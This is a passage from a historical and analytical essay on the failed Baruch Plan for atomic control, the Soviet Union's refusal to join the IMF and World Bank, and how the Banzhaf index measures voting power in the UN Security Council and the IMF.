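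A Soviet amendment of 1947 might have narrowed the gap by letting the control body decide by majority vote "in appropriate cases". Bernhard Bechhoefer, a State Department official who wrote a history of the talks, thought the Americans should have explored which cases these were. Doing so might have moved the dispute from the Security Council veto, on which neither side would yield, to the less sensitive question of inspectors' powers. He blamed Baruch's rigidity, although Baruch had resigned by the start of that year.

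Each side wanted the other to give up its protection first. The Baruch Plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines to inspection and abandon its bomb programme while the Americans kept their bombs. Under the Soviet treaty, the United States would have destroyed its bombs while Soviet territory remained closed.

### Ten votes to none

The Commission adopted its first report, based largely on the American proposals, at the end of December 1946. Ten of its twelve members voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. According to a news report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, Gromyko renewed his demand for an early ban on atomic weapons on the morning of the vote. The Commission's report placed the ban inside a single treaty covering the whole system of control.

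The vote took place in the Commission, although Zaidi and Dafoe place it in the Security Council. The Commission had no veto, so the Soviet Union could not stop the report there, but it could stop the Council from acting on it. In March 1947 the Council sent the matter back for more work. The Commission adopted a second report that September by ten votes to one, with Poland abstaining, and in May 1948 it reported that it had reached an impasse. The Soviet Union then vetoed a Council resolution approving all three reports. The General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan that autumn by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, but its resolution was not binding.

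The December vote gives a rough test of the claim about the majority. Canada was the only member of the Commission without a seat on the Council, so nine of the Council's eleven members had sided with the United States. If they had voted the same way on a punishment, the motion would have passed with two votes to spare. The vote shows that the Americans could assemble a majority for their design, but it is weaker evidence of what that majority would have done in a crisis. Approving a plan for inspecting uranium mines did not commit a government to vote for war against the Soviet Union, and some of the nine would surely have hesitated.

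### American doubts about the veto clause

Many Americans thought Baruch was wrong to insist on punishments. When he met the Acheson and Lilienthal groups, they unanimously opposed writing them into the plan because they thought the idea was politically unworkable at the time. Lilienthal admitted that his scheme was only a warning device, but he and Acheson maintained that nobody could have absolute security. Of the military leaders Baruch consulted, General Eisenhower and Admiral Nimitz doubted that sanctions would be effective or acceptable, while General Spaatz of the air force supported them.

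Another criticism was that the clause would have made little practical difference. If the Soviet Union had seized the Authority's plants and vetoed any response, the United States and its allies could still have gone to war. If they were unwilling to fight, a vote of nine to two would not have stopped the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore judge that the veto was "probably strategically worthless" in a breakdown. Baruch could have answered, with some force, that a commitment made in advance deters violators and saves weeks of debate. But the clause also had a diplomatic drawback. Bechhoefer thought it let the Soviet Union reject the plan "for the wrong reason", by defending the UN's voting rules instead of explaining what inspection it would accept.

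American policy on the veto was inconsistent. When the great powers drafted the UN Charter in 1945, the United States wanted a veto so that nobody could order its forces into action without its consent. In 1948 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee reported that all the great powers would still vigorously oppose losing the veto over the use of force. Yet under Baruch's clause, seven other members could have ordered action that the United States opposed. Wu attributes this exception to terror of the bomb. A state could also give up its veto more easily when it expected to be in the majority, so Baruch's offer is poor evidence that the United States would have obeyed a majority it did not lead.

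### What Stalin wanted

Soviet documents now available show how closely Stalin supervised the talks. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, an essay by the historian David Holloway, introduces Stalin's exchange of cables with Molotov in the last months of 1946. On 27 October Molotov described the proposal he would make in a speech two days later, which treated a ban on atomic weapons as the most urgent part of disarmament. On 7 November he reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet position because it lacked any international control. He suggested adding a call for permanent control through special inspection bodies within the Security Council's system. Stalin approved the addition on 9 November, asking only that inspectors of atomic energy be separate from inspectors of general disarmament, whose work would be temporary.

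An earlier letter suggests a tactical reason for this change. On 12 October Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, had complained to Molotov and Lavrenti Beria, Stalin's security chief, that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense". Its position was weak, he wrote, because it seemed to reject verification altogether. The new point corrected this weakness and preserved the Soviet veto by keeping inspection within the Council's system. The cables are consistent with a government seeking a better public position, and they do not show that Stalin expected or wanted an agreement.

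Evidence from outside the cables supports the same conclusion more firmly. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and it continued throughout the negotiations. In October 1946 the Soviet diplomat Arkady Sobolev talked privately with Franklin Lindsay, an aide to Baruch. According to Lindsay's account, which the Department of Energy quotes, Sobolev said that his country wanted to pursue its own policies "without any interference or control from the outside". Lindsay concluded that even a halt in American bomb production would not persuade the Soviet Union to accept inspection. His account is second-hand and comes from the American side, but Gromyko's recollection agrees with it. Some forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb, and said Stalin understood that Truman would not give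 up his either.

American control was thus probably not Stalin's deciding objection. If Baruch had kept the veto and had the United States destroy its bombs sooner, Stalin would most likely have found other reasons to refuse. He may still have feared American control, since a ruler who expects others to dominate him has a strong reason to want his own bomb. No available document makes it possible to separate that fear from his wish for a bomb.

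American motives were mixed as well. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946, about when Baruch presented the plan, the US administration had given up whatever hope it had for international control and kept negotiating for propaganda, as the Soviet government did.

### Whether the objection was correct

Stalin's motives do not show whether the United States would have controlled the Authority. The five working questions about who controls an institution have different answers for the transition and for the finished Authority.

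| Question about the United States | While the stages lasted | After the last stage |
|---|---|---|
| Could it block decisions? | Yes, by refusing to hand over plants or bombs | No, not on punishments |
| Could it carry its own proposals? | Probably, with its usual supporters | Probably at first, less certainly later |
| Did it hold the plants, staff and secrets? | Yes, nearly all of them | It would keep its experience but not the dangerous plants |
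| Could others punish it? | By vote, but only it had atomic bombs | Yes, by joint war with ordinary weapons |
| Could it leave more cheaply than others? | Yes, by keeping its bombs | Perhaps, since it could rebuild fastest |

The Soviet objection was largely correct about the transition. Until other states had satisfied it, the United States would have had most of the powers that let one state dominate an institution. Equal voting would have made little difference, because the Council could not in practice have forced the only atomic power to disarm. An honest American government might have kept every promise, but a Soviet government would have had to rely on that honesty for years, like the slave with a kind master in Philip Pettit's account of domination.

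The case against the finished Authority is much weaker. The United States would have had no bombs, no veto over its own punishment and only one of eleven votes on the Council, so it would have needed the support of six other states. The majority that was friendly in 1946 might also have turned against it, as happened in the Security Council, where the United States cast its first veto in 1970. In the long run, a rule without vetoes might have constrained the Americans as much as anyone. This offered the Soviet Union little reassurance, because it would have faced an unfriendly majority first.

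The Soviet treaty would not have solved the problem either. It would have ended American dominance in atomic weapons within three months, but the strongest states would then have been exempt from punishment, and the state best at hiding a factory would have gained most. The Soviet proposal would have been stronger if it had set a date for destroying the American bombs and opened Soviet mines to inspectors on a matching schedule, but neither side offered such an exchange.

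Outside options help to explain why. Soviet leaders knew that they could build a bomb within a few years if they stayed out, while American estimates of the time they would need ranged from five years to twenty-five. Wu argues that these estimates encouraged the United States to think it could insist on its own terms. Joining would have protected the Soviet Union from a surprise atomic attack once the American bombs were gone, but the Soviet Union would have had to give up building a bomb, its route to equality, at the start. It stayed out and tested a bomb in August 1949.

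Zaidi and Dafoe call the plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough to produce it. They point to conflicting interests around the world, very different expectations of an agreement and a mistrust that had been growing since early 1945. If so, a better voting rule would not have saved the plan. They also warn against concluding too much from a single case. One large shock might have changed the decisions, and historians know far less about the Soviet side than the American. The failure is therefore weak evidence that no great power would ever accept such an authority. The details of the negotiations are better evidence of a narrower problem, which is that a charter can give every state an equal vote while the order in which states disarm leaves one of them in charge.

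## Votes by contribution: Stalin and Bretton Woods

On 29 December 1945, less than six months before Baruch presented his atomic plan, the Soviet Union told the United States that it could not yet sign the Bretton Woods agreements on the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, two institutions of largely American design. The Fund was meant to keep exchange rates steady and lend foreign currency to members that ran short of it, and the Bank was meant to finance reconstruction and development. The United States openly had more than twice as many votes as any other member at both institutions, whereas Baruch would offer it one vote among many. American control should therefore have been easier to complain about at the Fund and the Bank. Yet Soviet officials advised their government to join, and a Soviet delegate brought the charge before the United Nations only almost two years after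 the refusal.

### What a quota decided

The *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* (1945), as printed in U.S. Statutes at Large, gave each member a quota in dollars that determined its payment, its borrowing rights and its votes.

Each member paid its whole quota, partly in gold and the rest in its own currency. It owed in gold either a quarter of the quota or a tenth of its government's holdings of gold and dollars, whichever was smaller. The Soviet quota was $1,200 million, so the Soviet Union would have owed at most $300 million in gold. It would have owed less if its reserves were below $3,000 million, but it would have had to tell the Fund how large they were.

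A member borrowed by buying another country's currency with its own. The Soviet Union could normally have bought up to $300 million worth in any twelve months, until it had received $1,200 million more than it had paid in gold. The Fund could waive these limits. It could also cut off a member that used the money against the Fund's purposes. Its resources were not intended for relief or reconstruction.

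Each member had 250 votes, plus one for each $100,000 of its quota. When the Fund voted on waiving a borrowing limit or cutting a member off from borrowing, the count shifted in favour of lenders. A member gained one vote for every $400,000 of other members' net purchases of its currency, and a borrower lost votes at the same rate. If the Soviet Union had borrowed $400 million, it would have lost 1,000 of its 12,250 votes in any decision on waiving its own limit.

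In *The Bretton Woods Debates*, Mikesell (1994), a US Treasury economist who advised the conference's quota committee, calls using one quota for all these purposes illogical and unnecessary. In his view, the Fund could have based borrowing rights on trade, payments on reserves, and votes on economic and political importance. With a single quota, a country that wanted more influence had to contribute more money, and a rich country that contributed more gained influence whether or not others wanted it to.

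### Rank first, formula afterwards

Contribution explains less about the votes than the rules suggest, because the Americans chose the ranking of the largest members before anyone calculated a quota. In April 1943 Harry Dexter White, the Treasury official who designed the Fund, asked Mikesell for a formula that would give the United States a quota of about $2,900 million, Britain and its colonies about half that, the Soviet Union slightly less than Britain, and China somewhat less again. President Roosevelt and his secretary of state had agreed on this order for the four main wartime allies.

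Mikesell spent four days trying combinations of figures. His final formula added 2% of national income, 5% of gold and dollar holdings, 10% of average imports and 10% of the largest variation in exports. It then raised the total by the ratio of exports to national income. Only the United States and Britain had official figures for national income, so he estimated other countries' incomes. He admits to taking "a certain amount of freedom" to reach the quotas White wanted.

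Even so, the formula gave the Soviet Union only $763 million. The Treasury raised this to $900 million by January 1944, and the conference raised it to $1,200 million. Mikesell estimated that France's trade and income would have justified $700 million to $800 million, but it got $450 million, behind China's $550 million. When the head of the French delegation, Pierre Mendès-France, demanded an explanation, the Treasury secretary told him that Roosevelt had promised China fourth place. Mikesell had orders not to reveal the formula, and he tried to make the process look as scientific as possible.

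This history counts both for and against the Soviet case. The Americans had arranged the votes to suit themselves and had kept the method from most delegates. But they had also given the Soviet Union more than one and a half times what the formula allowed, at France's expense. White's first draft, in 1942, had put the American share of quotas at 61% and the Soviet share at about 3%. At Bretton Woods the shares were 31% and 14%.

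### The votes with and without the Soviet Union

The *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* lists quotas for the 44 countries at the conference that add up to $8,800 million, which gives 88,000 votes. Basic votes add another 11,000, for a total of 99,000. The United States had 27,500 votes for its quota and 250 basic votes, or 28.0% of the total. Panama, with a quota of half a million dollars, had 255 votes, all but five of them basic.

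The table's last column leaves out the Soviet Union, Australia and New Zealand, which had not joined by the deadline at the end of 1945. A few smaller changes in membership hardly affect the result.

| Member | Quota ($ million) | Votes | Share if all 44 joined | Share without the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,750 | 27,750 | 28.0% | 33.1% |
| Britain | 1,300 | 13,250 | 13.4% | 15.8% |
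| Soviet Union | 1,200 | 12,250 | 12.4% | – |
| China | 550 | 5,750 | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| France | 450 | 4,750 | 4.8% | 5.7% |
| India | 400 | 4,250 | 4.3% | 5.1% |
| All others | 2,150 | 31,000 | 31.3% | 33.4% |

The result agrees with *Toward Universal Membership*, a chapter of the IMF's official history, which puts the American share at one-third when the Fund began. The Soviet delegate later complained of American dominance, which the Soviet Union had increased by staying out.

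The change mattered most for coalitions. The Fund took ordinary decisions by a simple majority of votes cast. With everyone present, the United States and Britain would have had 41% between them and needed several other members. Without the three absent countries, they had 49%. The Bank distributed votes in nearly the same way. The New Zealand Delegation's *United Nations Monetary and Financial Conference* (1944), a report to its parliament, gives the United States 31.4% of the Bank's votes, Britain 13.0% and the Soviet Union 12.0%. On those figures, the Soviet absence alone would have raised the American and British share from 44% to just over half.

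The Soviet Union also gave up some power to block decisions. A change in quotas needed four-fifths of all votes, so the United States could block one alone. The Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia would together have had about 16% of the votes, and could have blocked a change with the support of any one of France, India or China. The Soviet Union would also have had its own veto over changing the value of all currencies against gold together, which needed the approval of every member with a tenth or more of the quotas. Only the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had quotas that large. The veto would have been useful to the Soviet Union because it mined a great deal of gold.

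Each of the five members with the largest quotas could also appoint an executive director to the board that ran the Fund day to day. India took the place the Soviet Union left empty.

### The bargaining of 1944

Soviet and American experts began talks on the Fund early in 1944. *The Economic Roots of the Cold War* (Minkova 2018) traces these talks through Russian archives. The Americans rejected almost every Soviet amendment at first, but in mid-March they made counter-offers on most of the disputed points: the rouble's exchange rate, a smaller gold payment for countries badly damaged by the war, how much economic data members had to give the Fund, and how binding its decisions would be. The Soviet experts concluded at this stage that membership would bring no economic gain and that its value lay in Soviet influence over international affairs.

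Soviet delegates also objected to the voting rules. Mikesell reports that at a preparatory meeting in Atlantic City just before Bretton Woods, the Soviet Union was among several countries that disliked the close link between quotas and votes. It lost that argument, but it got the larger quota it wanted and a clause that let a member change its currency's official value without the Fund's consent if the change did not affect other members' international transactions. The clause suited a country whose government conducted all its foreign trade and set its prices at home. The Soviet Union was less successful on gold, because the final payment rules contained no discount for war damage.

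The dispute over data was about secrecy. Members had to report their gold reserves and gold production, their trade with each country, their national income, their prices and much else. According to the Cato Institute, the Soviet delegation opposed reporting gold holdings and several other statistics, and Mikesell writes that the Russians regarded their reserves as equivalent to their most important military secrets. The final text softened the requirement a little, since the Fund had to allow for what a member was able to supply. The Fund also could not ask for details that exposed the affairs of individual firms, though it could still ask for the size of the Soviet gold reserve.

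The Soviet delegates consulted Moscow constantly, and Minkova says they made their last concessions with the Kremlin's agreement. A quarrel over the Bank nearly kept them from signing. They refused to subscribe more than $900 million to it, because a subscription to the Bank brought liabilities rather than borrowing rights. The Americans raised their own subscription from $2,750 million to $3,175 million to help fill the gap. At the closing session Moscow suddenly accepted $1,200 million, but the American increase stood. The United States had a larger share of the votes at the Bank than at the Fund partly because the Soviet Union had tried to pay less.

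Mikhail Stepanov, the head of the Soviet delegation, signed the conference's Final Act on 22 July 1944. His signature did not commit his government, because every country still had to decide whether to join.

### Advice to join, and a refusal

In March 1945 the Soviet government appointed a commission to study membership of the Fund and the Bank. On 27 November the commission recommended joining the Fund before 31 December, because after that date the Fund could set the terms of entry. Officials also drafted a resolution by which the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, would approve membership. Minkova takes these papers as signs that the Soviet Union was about to join. They show that officials had prepared for a decision to join, but they are weaker evidence that Stalin had made that decision.

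Molotov received another report from his staff on 21 December. They argued that the United States and other countries would see membership as proof that the Soviet Union wanted to cooperate. They warned that a refusal would help "reactionary elements" in American and British finance who opposed such cooperation. The Fund's agreement came into force on 27 December. Two days later Molotov told Averell Harriman, the American ambassador in Moscow, that his government found it impossible to sign "at that time". He said it needed to study the matter further in light of post-war economic conditions.

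His answer did not rule out Soviet membership, and for some months both sides acted as if it might happen. Moscow allowed Poland and Czechoslovakia to join. In March 1946 a Soviet observer attended the first meeting of the Fund's governors, who extended the original terms of entry to the end of the year. The Soviet Union let this deadline pass too.

Pechatnov (2017), in *The Soviet Union and the Bretton Woods Conference*, also worked from Russian archives. He finds that the experts understood the Fund and the Bank well and consistently preferred to join both, until the Kremlin overruled them out of Cold War calculation. This fits with the experts' doubts in 1944 about economic gain, since they could expect little money from the Fund and still think a great power should have a seat there.

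### Why Stalin stayed out

Historians have found no document in which Stalin gives his reasons. Minkova adds that many files remain sealed and that archivists decide which open files a researcher sees. Every explanation is therefore an inference from timing, other people's papers or what the Soviet government did next.

The lack of an American loan is the explanation with the most evidence. In January 1945 Molotov asked the United States for $6 billion over thirty years to buy industrial equipment. This was five times the Soviet quota in the Fund, and the money could have gone to reconstruction, which the Fund did not finance. The American Treasury secretary suggested lending more, on easier terms, but by the end of the year the United States had not agreed to lend anything.

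Britain, meanwhile, had just secured a loan of $3,750 million. Mikesell thinks Parliament would probably not have accepted Bretton Woods without it, so Britain had in effect been paid to join. Minkova believes the Soviet Union hoped to be paid for joining in the same way. Her best evidence is a set of instructions for Soviet trade negotiators, drawn up in May 1946 and approved by the party's Central Committee. If the United States granted a loan and settled the wartime supply debts, the delegation could announce that the Soviet Union was ready to join the Fund and the Bank.

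The instructions show what the Soviet Union would have accepted in May, but they may not explain Stalin's decision in December. Nobody tested the offer. In February 1946 the United States had insisted on discussing the loan together with many other matters, including American property claims and economic policy in Eastern Europe. The two governments spent the following months exchanging notes about the agenda.

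A variation on this explanation is that Stalin feared looking weak. If the Soviet Union had signed without a loan, London and Washington might have concluded that Moscow needed them more than they needed Moscow. Minkova thinks this motive very probable but concedes that nobody has proved it. It explains, as the loan alone does not, why Stalin passed up an easy opportunity to join in December, when joining would not have prevented him from asking for money later. But it rests on a guess about his state of mind.

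Secrecy is a less convincing explanation for the refusal because the Soviet delegation already knew about the reporting duties when it signed in July 1944, and the commission knew about them when it recommended membership. Stalin may still have cared more about secrecy than his officials did. He could sign the Final Act without revealing any secrets, but membership would have required the figures. Mikesell similarly suspects that the refusal was part of a general Soviet withdrawal from the capitalist countries, and that the leadership worried about the loyalty of officials who worked with the West.

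The American share of the votes had not changed since 1944, and Soviet officials still treated a seat as a source of influence. Both facts are hard to reconcile with the view that American control was the deciding reason the Soviet Union stayed out. The instructions of May 1946 are even harder to reconcile with it, because under them a loan would have been enough to bring the Soviet Union in, even though it would not have reduced the American vote.

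The importance of those votes depended on who was using them, however. In the summer of 1944 the United States and the Soviet Union were allies fighting Germany. By December 1945 they were quarrelling over Eastern Europe, and Truman was president. A government may refuse a minority position beside a rival that it would accept beside a friend. American control was therefore probably one of Stalin's objections, though enough money could have outweighed it. He most likely put off the decision because the benefits of joining were small and relations were getting worse, and the postponement became permanent when no loan came.

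### The charge at the United Nations

On 13 October 1947 A. A. Arutiunian, chief economic adviser to the Soviet delegation, told a UN committee that the United States was trying to use the Fund and the Bank as instruments of its foreign policy. The Greymouth Evening Star's *Soviet Alleges U.S. Manipulation of World Bank* (1947) reports his claims that the United States had "a virtual veto power" over both institutions, and that they were losing their independence and lending only to countries it approved of. His main example was the Bank's $195 million loan to the Netherlands that August. Dutch troops had attacked the Indonesian republic in July, and Arutiunian said the Bank was promoting war in the Netherlands East Indies.

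Willard Thorp replied for the United States that the Bank had been studying the loan for some time before the conflict reached the Security Council. He said the Council had not recommended economic sanctions against the Netherlands, so the Bank had approved the loan without bringing politics into it. Thorp's answer is convincing about the Bank's motive, since a loan already under study was probably not a reward for the attack. It is less convincing about the loan's effect, because money for Dutch reconstruction freed other Dutch money for the army whatever the Bank intended, and ignoring the war favored the Dutch.

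### How far the early record supports him

With a third of the votes in the Fund, the United States could block a change in quotas, which needed four-fifths of the votes, or in the rates charged to borrowers, which needed three-quarters. The other members could have outvoted it on most other matters if they had united. Today the United States still has a veto over the most important decisions.

Arutiunian was closer to the truth about the Bank, though for a reason unconnected with its voting rules. Every member could refuse to let the Bank lend the currency that the member had paid in, and the Bank needed a member's approval to borrow in its market. But countries recovering from the war needed dollars to buy mostly American goods, and the Bank could raise dollars mainly in the United States. The American government could therefore stop almost any useful loan. Mikesell knew of no case in which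 a refusal had prevented the Bank from using a currency. This is weak evidence that the power had no effect, since the Bank's managers had little reason to propose a loan that they expected Washington to block.

The Bank's four loans of 1947 went to France, the Netherlands, Denmark and Luxembourg, all of them on good terms with the United States. Poland, a member, wanted to borrow for its coal mines but received no loan. Yugoslavia received its first loan in 1949, the year after its break with Stalin. This pattern matches what Arutiunian alleged, but cautious lending might have produced much the same list. The American delegation at Bretton Woods had wanted the Bank to lend conservatively, and the Bank had to persuade American investors to buy its bonds. With so few loans, it is hard to tell political preferences from financial ones, and officials in Washington may not have separated the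 two themselves.

The Fund's record in those years is mixed. In April 1948 it agreed that countries receiving aid under the Marshall Plan, the American programme for Western Europe, should ask it for dollars only in exceptional cases. This was American policy, but it restricted America's friends. The founding meeting at Savannah, Georgia, in March 1946 is a stronger sign of American control. Governments had ratified the agreements by then, and Mikesell recalls that the American delegation saw no further need to bargain carefully with the others. The meeting adopted decisions already made in Washington, including the choice of Washington as the headquarters. Mikesell also says that the committees at Bretton Woods gave "a facade of democratic procedure" to results that the American and British delegations had largely settled in advance. He was a member of the American team, so his account is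 better evidence than anything in Arutiunian's speech.

Poland left the Fund in March 1950, under Soviet pressure according to the IMF. Its ambassador in Washington wrote that the Fund had become "a submissive instrument" of the American government. His letter adds little support to the Soviet charge, because Poland had joined under a coalition government but by 1950 was a one-party state under Soviet control.

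The Fund was stricter with Czechoslovakia than with China. Czechoslovakia had to leave at the end of 1954 because it would not supply information that the Fund needed to assess its exchange rate. The Chinese Nationalist government continued to represent all of China, although it had lost the mainland in 1949 and ruled only Taiwan. It did not report an official value for its currency until 1970, and until then it paid only a token part of China's quota. Between 1950 and 1954 Czechoslovakia repeatedly moved to expel China, with occasional support from Poland, India and Yugoslavia, and lost every time.

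The Fund had legal grounds in both cases. Its rules allowed a country that had been under enemy occupation to delay reporting its currency's value, and China could not borrow while its payment was outstanding. Most members also still recognised the Nationalists. But the Soviet Union's ally lost its membership for breaking a rule, while an ally of the United States was exempted for more than twenty years. The United States did not need a veto in either case, because a majority of the votes was already on its side.

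## Measuring who controls a vote

In the IMF's early years the United States had a third of the votes and usually got its way. A third of the votes can bring much more or much less than a third of the control, because the effect of a vote depends on how many votes a decision needs and how many the other members have. Voting power is how often a member's vote changes the outcome. One of the most common ways to calculate it is the Banzhaf index, named after John Banzhaf, an American lawyer who published it in 1965. Leech (2002), in *Voting power in the governance of the International Monetary Fund*, credits the basic idea to the British scientist Lionel Penrose, who published it in 1946.

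### Counting decisive votes

In these calculations, a coalition is any group of members that votes yes, and it wins if it has enough votes. A member is critical to a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without it. A member's Banzhaf index is the number of winning coalitions in which it is critical, divided by the sum of these numbers for all members. If ηᵢ is the number for member i in a body of n members, the index is ηᵢ / (η₁ + η₂ + … + ηₙ).

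Suppose A has 50 votes, B has 49 and C has one, and a decision needs 51. Three coalitions can win.

| Winning coalition | Votes | Critical members |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 99 | A and B |
| A and C | 51 | A and C |
| A, B and C | 100 | A |

A is critical three times and B and C once each, for a total of five. A therefore has 60% of the voting power, and B and C have 20% each. B's 49 votes give it no more power than C's single vote, because A can win with either of them, while B and C together fall one vote short.

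If B hands one vote to A, the votes become 51, 48 and 1. A coalition now wins if and only if it includes A, so A has all the power. The same is true of any member whose votes reach the threshold, as long as the threshold is more than half. One recent plan for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially all economically useful mental work, would give the United States 52% of the votes, and so all the power over decisions made by simple majority. The founders of Intelsat, an international satellite organisation that dates from 1964, chose thresholds that its largest member could not reach alone.

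A member can also be powerless when no single member has a majority. From 1958 to 1972, in the council of the European Economic Community, the European Union's predecessor, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A decision normally needed twelve of the seventeen votes. Luxembourg could change the result only if the other countries voting yes had exactly eleven votes, which was impossible because each of them had an even number. Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, calls this probably the most famous case of votes without power.

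### Vetoes in the Security Council

The UN Security Council now has fifteen members, and any decision not about procedure needs nine votes, including those of all five permanent members. A winning coalition must therefore contain the permanent five and at least four of the ten elected members. There are 848 such coalitions, and each permanent member is critical in all of them. An elected member is critical only when exactly three of the other nine elected members have joined the permanent five, which happens in 84 coalitions.

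The counts add up to 5 × 848 + 10 × 84 = 5,080. Each permanent member has 848/5,080 of the power, or 16.7%, and each elected member has 84/5,080, or 1.7%. *Weighted simple games and the topology of simplicial complexes* (2022) finds the same shares. The calculation assumes that everyone votes yes or no, but in practice a permanent member can abstain without blocking a decision.

A veto is equivalent to having enough votes that no proposal can pass without them. *Towards a Switching-Algebraic Theory of Weighted Monotone Voting Systems* (2023) restates the Security Council's voting rule this way, giving each permanent member seven votes and each elected member one, with 39 needed to pass. If one permanent member refuses, all the other members together have only 38.

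In 1946 the Council had eleven members and a threshold of seven votes. By the same method, each permanent member had 18.1% of the power and each elected member had 1.6%. *Designing Stable Elections* (2020) concludes that the enlargement of 1965 moved power towards the elected members. This was mostly because there were four more of them, as each one's share hardly changed.

Baruch's clause removing the veto on atomic punishments would have given each of the eleven members 9.1% of the formal voting power over them. Every permanent member would have lost half its formal power over punishments, so the United States and the Soviet Union would have given up the same amount. Each elected member would have had nearly six times as much as before.

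### The American veto at the IMF today

According to Petróczy's figures, the United States has 16.49% of the votes on the IMF's Board of Governors, Japan has 6.14% and China has 6.08%. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, but the most important ones, such as changes to quotas and to the Fund's charter, need 85%. The other 190 members together have 83.51%, so they cannot pass such a decision without the United States.

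No other member can block such a decision alone. China, India, Russia and Brazil together have 13.5% of the votes, and would need another member with about Mexico's share to get past 15%. Germany, France, Italy, the Netherlands and Belgium have 15.4% and could block a decision if they voted together.

The threshold was 80% until 1969, when, as Leech explains, members raised it so that the United States could contribute a smaller share of the money and keep its veto. The veto now also lets the United States block changes to the distribution of votes. China's share of world output rose from 3.6% in 2000 to 17.7% in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China’s Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026), and no other member has so large a gap between its output and its votes. But giving China more votes means changing quotas, which requires American consent.

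The current round of quota reform would not close the gap. It would raise every quota by 50% without redistributing votes, according to the Brazilian news report *Para FMI, Brasil e Índia não precisam de empréstimos* (2026). The governors approved it in December 2023, but it also needs the consent of members with 85% of the quotas, which gives the US Congress a veto of its own. In October 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he was still working to get Congress's approval. IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'* reports that he wanted any later redistribution to use a new formula.

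In April, the IMF (2026) published principles that call for quota shares to better reflect members' positions in the world economy, and for gradual reform without "excessive change" in any member's share in a single review. The Standard's *China's funding of development institutions is up sharply* reports that American and other Western officials have slowed changes that would give China more votes, arguing that members have not agreed on a redistribution and that China is not transparent enough.

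China took a similar position when it led the creation of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in 2016. It has 26.4% of the votes there, enough to block the most important decisions, which need three-quarters of the votes.

### Blocking decisions and carrying them

Petróczy uses the Banzhaf index and finds that the United States has 23.3% of the voting power in the IMF when decisions need a simple majority, well above its share of the votes. When decisions need 85% of the votes, the United States and China each have only 2.9% of the voting power. This seems strange at first, because only the United States, of the two, has a veto at that threshold.

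Part of the explanation is that a single index combines two abilities, which the American sociologist James Coleman separated in 1971. A member's power to block is the share of winning coalitions that would lose if it left. Its power to carry a proposal is the share of losing coalitions that would win if it joined. *Voting in the European Union* points out that both are proportional to the member's Banzhaf index at any one threshold. When the threshold rises, however, they move in opposite directions.

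In the example where A, B and C hold 50, 49 and 1 votes, there are eight possible coalitions, counting the case in which nobody votes yes. With 51 votes needed, three of them win and five lose. A can block all three winning coalitions, so its power to block is 100%. It can turn three of the five losing coalitions into winners, so its power to carry is 60%. If a decision needs all 100 votes, only one coalition wins and any member can block it. A's power to block stays at 100%, but its power to carry falls to one in seven, or 14%. The power of B and C to block rises from a third each to 100%.

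Leech made the same calculation for the IMF's votes in 1999, when the United States had 17.55% and Japan 6.30%.

| Votes needed | Coalitions that win | US power to block | US power to carry | Japan's power to block | Japan's power to carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 76% | 76% | 17% | 17% |
| 60% | 22% | 98% | 28% | 41% | 12% |
| 70% | 3% | almost 100% | 3% | 79% | 3% |
| 85% | 0.001% | 100% | 0.001% | almost 100% | 0.001% |

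John Maynard Keynes, who led the British delegation at Bretton Woods, anticipated this result in 1943, when he wrote that an 80% rule would limit American power to make changes as much as it increased American power to stop them. Leech argues that the United States would gain influence if the Fund took every decision by simple majority. Petróczy prefers a threshold of 58% or 59%, at which each member's power comes closest to its share of the votes.

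Leech's advice assumes that a state wants change about as often as it wants to prevent it. The United States had designed most of the Fund's rules and could accept them, so losing the power to change them hurt it less than the table suggests. The exchange would be worse for China, which wants a new distribution of votes.

In an authority over a dangerous technology, the effect of a veto depends on what happens when members fail to agree. If the authority needs 85% of the votes to punish a violation, a violator with 16% can block its own punishment. If it needs 85% to license a new plant, the same member can block everyone else's plants but needs wide support to license its own.

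The figures for 85% assume that coalitions form at random. On that assumption, about one coalition in 80,000 would win, and the IMF would hardly ever change a quota. But governments negotiate before they vote, and Leech notes that the Fund rarely holds a formal vote at all. The assumption also makes Japan's power to block look almost equal to America's, because nearly all the random coalitions that reach 85% only just reach it and would fail without Japan. When every other member agrees, however, the United States can block a decision alone but Japan cannot. A veto matters most in this situation, which would be extremely rare if coalitions formed at random.

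### Members who vote together

The main objection to the Banzhaf index is that it treats members as independent, giving every coalition equal weight as if each government voted by tossing a coin. Petróczy describes a body in which one member has 20% of the votes and 300 small members share the rest equally. Under a simple majority, the large member has 99.9% of the power, because the small members' random votes nearly cancel out and its vote almost always decides the result. If most of the small members agreed, they could outvote the large member every time.

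Ten allies who always vote together act as one member with ten votes. In a body of twelve that decides by majority, they have all the power and the other two members have none, although a calculation that treated all twelve as independent would give each one-twelfth of the power. The Soviet Union made much the same point about the UN Atomic Energy Commission, where ten of the twelve members voted for the American plan in December 1946.

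A bloc gains power even before it has enough votes to win. The table applies the Banzhaf index to the Security Council of 1946 under Baruch's clause. It treats the bloc as a single member and every other member as independent.

| Members in the bloc | Power of the bloc | Power of each other member |
|---|---|---|
| No bloc | – | 9.1% |
| 4 | 46.7% | 7.6% |
| 6 | 86.1% | 2.8% |
| 7 or more | 100% | 0% |

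If the six Council members that backed the American plan in June 1946 had always voted together on punishments, the Soviet Union's share of voting power would have fallen from 18.1% under the old rule to 2.8%.

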